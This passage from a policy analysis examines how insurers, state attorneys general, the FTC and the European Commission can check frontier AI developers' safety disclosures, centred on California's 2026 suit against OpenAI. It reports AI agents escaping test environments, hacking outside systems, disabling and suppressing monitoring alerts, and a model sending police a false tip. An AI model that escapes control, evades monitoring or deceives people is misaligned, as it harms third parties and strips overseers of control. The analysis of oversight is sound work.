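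Marsh's *MythBusters*, a 2026 study with the University of St. Gallen, measured attacks instead. It used more than ten years of records on Marsh clients with under $1 billion in revenue. The researchers grouped companies whose risk had followed similar trends, then compared those that bought cyber insurance with those that never did, adjusting for size, industry and location. They found no evidence that buying insurance increased the risk of a ransomware attack. Marsh, an insurance broker, presented this as good news for buyers. If insurers' checks greatly improved security, one might expect insurance to reduce that risk, but the study didn't report a reduction either. It could have missed a small one.

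*Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023), an unpublished paper, reached a less favorable result. It used outside security scores from October 2022 to October 2023 for companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, midsize and small US listed companies. Companies with cyber insurance tended to have riskier systems and suffer more attacks, and the paper concludes that they were buying insurance instead of better defenses. The comparison can't establish that, because companies that expect an attack have more reason to buy insurance.

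Nobody has randomly assigned insurers' inspections, as the Gujarat researchers did with auditors. The other evidence is mostly descriptive. Talesh's book, based on interviews, observation and industry documents, calls cyber insurers' risk-management services "largely symbolic". The *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), which the policy group FDD submitted to the US Treasury, says that insurers still rely mainly on clients' own statements and haven't used claims to enforce the safeguards clients promised. The Travelers lawsuit was evidently an exception. FDD wants the government to share insurers' largest losses, so it has a reason to stress the market's failures.

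Trout points to recent improvements in cyber insurance. Insurers now scan clients' systems continuously and have agreed on some safeguards to require, including multifactor authentication. He also notes that cyber insurance is profitable even when premiums depend on crude measures such as company size. Insurers can therefore make money across thousands of clients without knowing which ones told the truth. With perhaps a dozen frontier developers to insure, they couldn't rely on averages in the same way and would have to examine each developer or stay out of the market.

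Continuous scanning would help insurers less with AI disclosures than with cybersecurity. A cyber insurer can find an unpatched server over the internet without asking the client, but evidence of an unreported AI incident is usually in private logs and staff messages, which an insurer can read only if the developer agrees.

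## What public authorities can do that private checkers cannot

A state attorney general can demand logs and staff messages that an insurer can see only with the developer's permission. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, demanded such records from OpenAI in 2026 and sued the company on November 16, alleging among other things that it had refused to provide most of what his office requested.

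### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). On September 30, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. The office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into incidents and risks involving the company's models. OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

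Before Bonta sued, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments ran under strict control and constant oversight, while staff ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and thwarted the investigation. According to the state, the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. KPBS reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking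 up about safety.

No court has ruled on the state's allegations, which it makes on "information and belief", the usual phrase for things a plaintiff believes but hasn't yet proved. At least one of them fits poorly with OpenAI's account. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, but OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that it had made the connection itself on July 20 and then told Hugging Face. The state may be referring to Hugging Face's public post of July 16, but settling who knew what and when would take internal messages.

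OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general. He told the Associated Press what the company had done since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

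Those steps are a better defense against the charge of carelessness than against the charge of withholding evidence. OpenAI could have published everything it knew about the Hugging Face incident and still refused to give the state its records of the other incidents. The complaint about being singled out is stronger, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into outside systems. But Bonta may still pursue other developers. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that he said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic.

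Private plaintiffs sued before the state did. A public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI over the attack on September 29, according to Atkins's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (2026). Four other nonprofits then sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated four days before the state's complaint.

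The nonprofits' account of the incidents relies on news coverage, such as an ABC News report that an Anthropic model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The state's complaint includes an incident count that OpenAI supplied during an official investigation. The nonprofits can also demand internal records if their case gets past its early stages, but Bonta could do so before suing.

### Why the state used older laws

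The first page of Bonta's complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code about public nuisances, but not SB 53. The state could still be relying on SB 53 in its unfair competition claim, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices and lets a plaintiff base a claim on violations of almost any other statute. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the unfair competition claim as concerning misleading statements and unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and doesn't mention SB 53.

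Bonta probably chose the older laws for their advantages over SB 53. SB 53 provides for a fine, but he also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that anyone at OpenAI knew it was false. OpenAI also can't use SB 53's good-faith exception.

Neither claim depends on the definition of a critical safety incident. If either did, OpenAI's lawyers would have quoted California's emergency office, which thought the Hugging Face hack fell below SB 53's threshold.

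The penalties are harder to compare. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

This is less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation of the Unfair Competition Law, so total penalties may be very large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

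The nuisance claim is less certain to succeed. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond traditional subjects such as blocked roads and polluted water. A California appeals court accepted a nuisance claim against makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one against an opioid maker in 2021.

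The state could still invoke SB 53 in the case. It alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, and if those policies are in the company's published safety framework, breaking them would also violate SB 53. Until the state makes that argument, the leading lawsuit over a frontier developer's safety claims may give other developers very little guidance on what SB 53 requires.

### Unpublished incidents and unreported ones

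The state uses "loss of control" in its ordinary sense, which covers much more than SB 53's critical safety incidents, so "more than 80 losses of control" does not mean that more than 80 reports are missing. An incident can therefore be absent from the public record for several reasons, most of them lawful.

| What happened | Did the developer break SB 53's reporting duty? | Who could establish this |
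|---|---|---|
| The incident fell outside the definition, and the developer kept it private | No | Someone with the underlying records |
| The incident met the definition, and the developer filed a confidential report on time | No | The Office of Emergency Services |
| The incident met the definition, and the developer filed nothing | Yes | Someone with both the records and the state's files |
| The developer never noticed the incident | Probably not, because the deadline runs from discovery | Someone who searches the raw logs |

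No public information shows how many of the 80 belong in each row. If the best known of them didn't meet the threshold, as the emergency office thinks, most of the others probably didn't either. But some may involve the kind of deception that counts even without an injury. The Associated Press reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

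California's government can compare the incident reports OpenAI filed with the company's underlying records, which would show which reports are missing. The state's emergency office has the reports, SB 53 lets it pass them to other state agencies, and the attorney general can demand the records. A bank or underwriter could make the same comparison only if OpenAI handed over both sets of documents.

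If one of the incidents did qualify, OpenAI's admission to the attorney general doesn't replace the report it owed to the emergency office.

The count came from OpenAI, so it can't include anything in the last row, and it depends on what OpenAI's staff considered a loss of control. IBTimes UK notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that connected to a website without permission and one that took over a server might each count as one case.

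### The powers compared

Private checkers mostly get access by agreement, while public authorities can use legal force. The authorities' own powers also differ a great deal.

| | Private checkers | State attorneys general | State agencies that receive reports | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled access | Only through a lawsuit | Subpoenas for documents and testimony | Required filings only | Demands for documents, testimony and special reports | Documents, information and access to the model |
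| Unwilling firms | Can refuse to lend, invest or insure | Can ask a court to enforce a subpoena | Depend largely on firms to file | Can ask a court to enforce a demand | Can fine a firm for refusing |
| Confidential safety reports | If the developer shares them | Can obtain them | Receive them | Can demand them | Receives them, mostly unredacted |
| Changing practices or stopping a release | By contract | By court order | No | By its own order, a settlement or a court order | Can require changes or a recall |
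| Penalties | Lost business; damages | Up to $1 million or $3 million per violation of the AI laws; other laws add more | New York and Illinois: $1,000 a day over ownership statements | Mostly for breaking an earlier order or a rule | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whom they serve | Clients, investors or a cause | State residents | State residents | US consumers | The EU public |
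| Used on frontier safety so far | Assessments, lawsuits | Subpoenas, one suit over agents' hacking | California assessed the Hugging Face attack | Investigation | No fine or recall known |

A company that receives a subpoena from the attorney general can object that the demand is too broad, redact what it sends and delay its response until the attorney general persuades a judge to enforce the subpoena. The state can also sue, which lets its lawyers question engineers under oath. Shareholders' lawyers can eventually do this too, but the state doesn't first have to plead securities fraud or show that it lost money.

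State attorneys general can investigate an AI developer without a special AI law, and the developer can't choose to deal only with the friendlier states, as it could by refusing to admit a private assessor. In June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about subjects that included its models, company policies and treatment of minors (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). In August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered the company to produce documents under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers about the attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

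Public authorities can also act quickly when anyone can see the harm. In January 2026, California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation of sexual images that people had made with xAI's Grok, and within the same week he ordered the company to stop, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). Investigators could look at the images themselves, but they can't examine an agent's escape from a test environment until someone inside the company produces the logs.

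Bonta also has an agreement with OpenAI that he could enforce without proving that any event was a critical safety incident. According to Shopifreaks, he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025 after it signed the agreement, which contains security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. The agreement binds only OpenAI, which needed his clearance because a charity controlled it.

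New York's register of large developers addresses the more basic question of whether the law covers a company at all. A developer that registers has accepted that the law covers it and can hardly deny this later. But a company that wrongly decides it is below the threshold won't register, so the state needs to check the register against other evidence, such as suppliers' records of rented chips.

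The FTC can act against deceptive statements by almost any US company. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, so it typically negotiates an order that lasts up to 20 years. If the company breaks the order, the FTC seeks penalties. An official confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating the AI industry.

On paper, the European Commission is the strongest of these authorities. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, test a model itself and examine source code. It can fine a developer for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But these powers are only months old, and they mainly concern models on the EU market. The Commission could not have recalled the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, for example, because it was an unreleased prototype.

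### Where public oversight breaks down

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack on July 21, and California sued 118 days later. That is fast for a lawsuit of this size, but slow for an industry where models can become obsolete within months. A judgment could take years, and by then the records may describe models, safeguards and teams that no longer exist.

Bonta's complaint lists eight of his office's lawyers besides himself. There is no public count of how many people in the office can tell a well-run model evaluation from a bad one. If a state hired ten technical examiners who each worked 220 days a year and divided their time equally among a dozen developers, each developer would get about 183 days a year. That is little more than a third of the roughly 500 working days that Apollo plans to spend on its assessment at OpenAI. The state would probably also have to recruit the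 examiners at lower pay than the developers offer.

Secrecy also limits public authorities. California officials generally may reveal what they learn from subpoenaed private records only in court or within the government. The public learned of the 80 incidents because Bonta sued. If he had investigated and found nothing wrong, or settled quietly, the count might never have become public. A watchdog that files a complaint with his office can't make him investigate or say what he found, as the Midas Project discovered with GPT-5.3-Codex.

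Politics can also affect enforcement. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that AI companies brought California $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. That gives the state an obvious reason to go easy on them. President Trump also signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, and Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. But politics can also encourage lawsuits, because most attorneys general are elected and suing a famous company attracts attention whether or not the evidence is strong.

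The authorities' greatest weakness is that they still depend heavily on what the company admits. The state concedes that it doesn't know the full extent of OpenAI's violations, which it blames on the company's lack of transparency. Much of the evidence in its complaint comes from OpenAI's own publications, and OpenAI could give a count of 80 only because it had searched its logs. A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that publishing incidents, or looking for them too hard, helps the state build a case.

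A discount for prompt reporting can reduce this problem, but the discount has to be large. If *p* is the chance that a violation comes to light anyway and *F* is the full penalty, then for a company that weighs only the money, reporting pays when

reduced penalty < *p* × *F*

If a violation carries a $1 million fine and a 10% chance of exposure, the penalty for a company that reports itself would have to be under $100,000 to make reporting worthwhile. American aviation regulators usually waive the sanction for a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days to a system run by NASA, which removes names before the regulator sees the report. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and a similar rule for AI should exclude deliberate concealment. Without a deadline, a company would wait to report until exposure seemed likely.

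Even constant access doesn't guarantee that an authority will act. Federal bank examiners worked inside Wells Fargo for years while its employees opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The examiners' agency later found that they had known in 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about the bank's sales practices and had not investigated properly. The *Los Angeles Times*, which had no legal powers over the bank, exposed the practices in 2013, and Los Angeles's city attorney sued in 2015 under the same Unfair Competition Law that Bonta is using. The bank paid $185 million in 2016 to settle with the city attorney and two federal regulators.

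### Combining public powers and private expertise

Public authorities can force a developer to open its records, but private specialists are more likely to understand them. Several designs combine that power and expertise, and the table shows who would control each design. The entry for a FINRA-style body is based on the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokerage firms.

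| Design | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who sees the evidence | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in a state lawsuit | The attorney general | The state | The experts and both sides' lawyers, under court secrecy rules | The court |
| Assessor under an FTC order | The company, with FTC approval | The company | The assessor; the FTC gets the reports | The FTC, through the courts |
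| Experts appointed under the EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission | The experts and the Commission | The Commission |
| Government examiners with assigned verifiers | The government, from an accredited list | A levy or public money, if the fee is to be independent too | The examiners and the verifier | The government |
| FINRA-style body | The body, which sends its own examiners | Member companies, through compulsory fees | The body and the agency above it | The body, subject to appeal |

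The first design needs no new law. Bonta could hire AI evaluators to examine whatever OpenAI has to produce in the lawsuit, including the security messages that the company's embedded assessors can't read. He may have trouble finding evaluators, because METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire all now have agreements with OpenAI and would have a conflict of interest. Other developers may also be less willing to give access to an evaluator that has testified against a developer.

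An outside assessor can fail even under a government order, as Facebook's did. Facebook's 2012 settlement of FTC privacy charges required it to hire an outside assessor every two years. The accounting firm PwC covered the period from early 2015 to early 2017 and found Facebook's privacy controls effective, although Facebook had learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and changed the terms of the order. The agency can now approve or remove the assessor, who must gather evidence independently instead of relying mainly on managers' assertions. Both changes would also improve the Illinois audit, and neither requires the state to employ AI experts.

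The AI Act already lets the Commission appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts must be independent of any AI developer, which may rule out many of the best-informed people. The Commission can use them only for its own evaluations, so they don't provide a regular check on every disclosure.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has a more ambitious plan in which government examiners would inspect developers with help from accredited verifiers whom the government would assign. This comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, because developers could no longer choose a lenient auditor. Examiners could also recheck some of the verifiers' work and compare it with confidential incident reports. Assigning verifiers doesn't determine who pays them, though, so the government should also set and collect the fee.

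Apart from the shortage of specialists, the main objection to the plan is that it would give one government so much control. An administration that wanted AI companies to move faster could assign undemanding verifiers or accredit hardly anyone. Publishing each assignment and the verifier's conclusions would at least let outsiders notice. Letting state attorneys general see the full reports would also help, because a state could then act on a violation that federal officials chose to ignore.

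Another proposal would create an industry standards body modeled on FINRA. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA and pay its fees. It writes rules, examines members, and can fine them or bar them from the industry. A member that refuses to hand over documents can lose its right to do business. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. FINRA can also pay higher salaries than a government agency, and the same ability would help an AI body hire people who might otherwise work for the developers.

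FINRA's powers depend on the federal law that requires brokers to join. An AI body without such a law would resemble the White House Accord, and a developer that disliked its findings could leave. Congress would also have to have a public agency supervise the body. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much government power unsupervised.

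The small number of AI developers is a more serious difficulty. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so few of them can do much damage by objecting to its budget. If an AI body's fees were proportional to revenue, a developer with 40% of the industry's sales would pay 40% of the fees. Its rivals might want strict examinations of the leader, but all the members would benefit from a narrow definition of an incident. A board with a majority from outside the industry would help, as would fees that members can't withhold or vote to cut. The overseeing agency would also need the right to examine developers directly, so that it could check the industry body's work itself.
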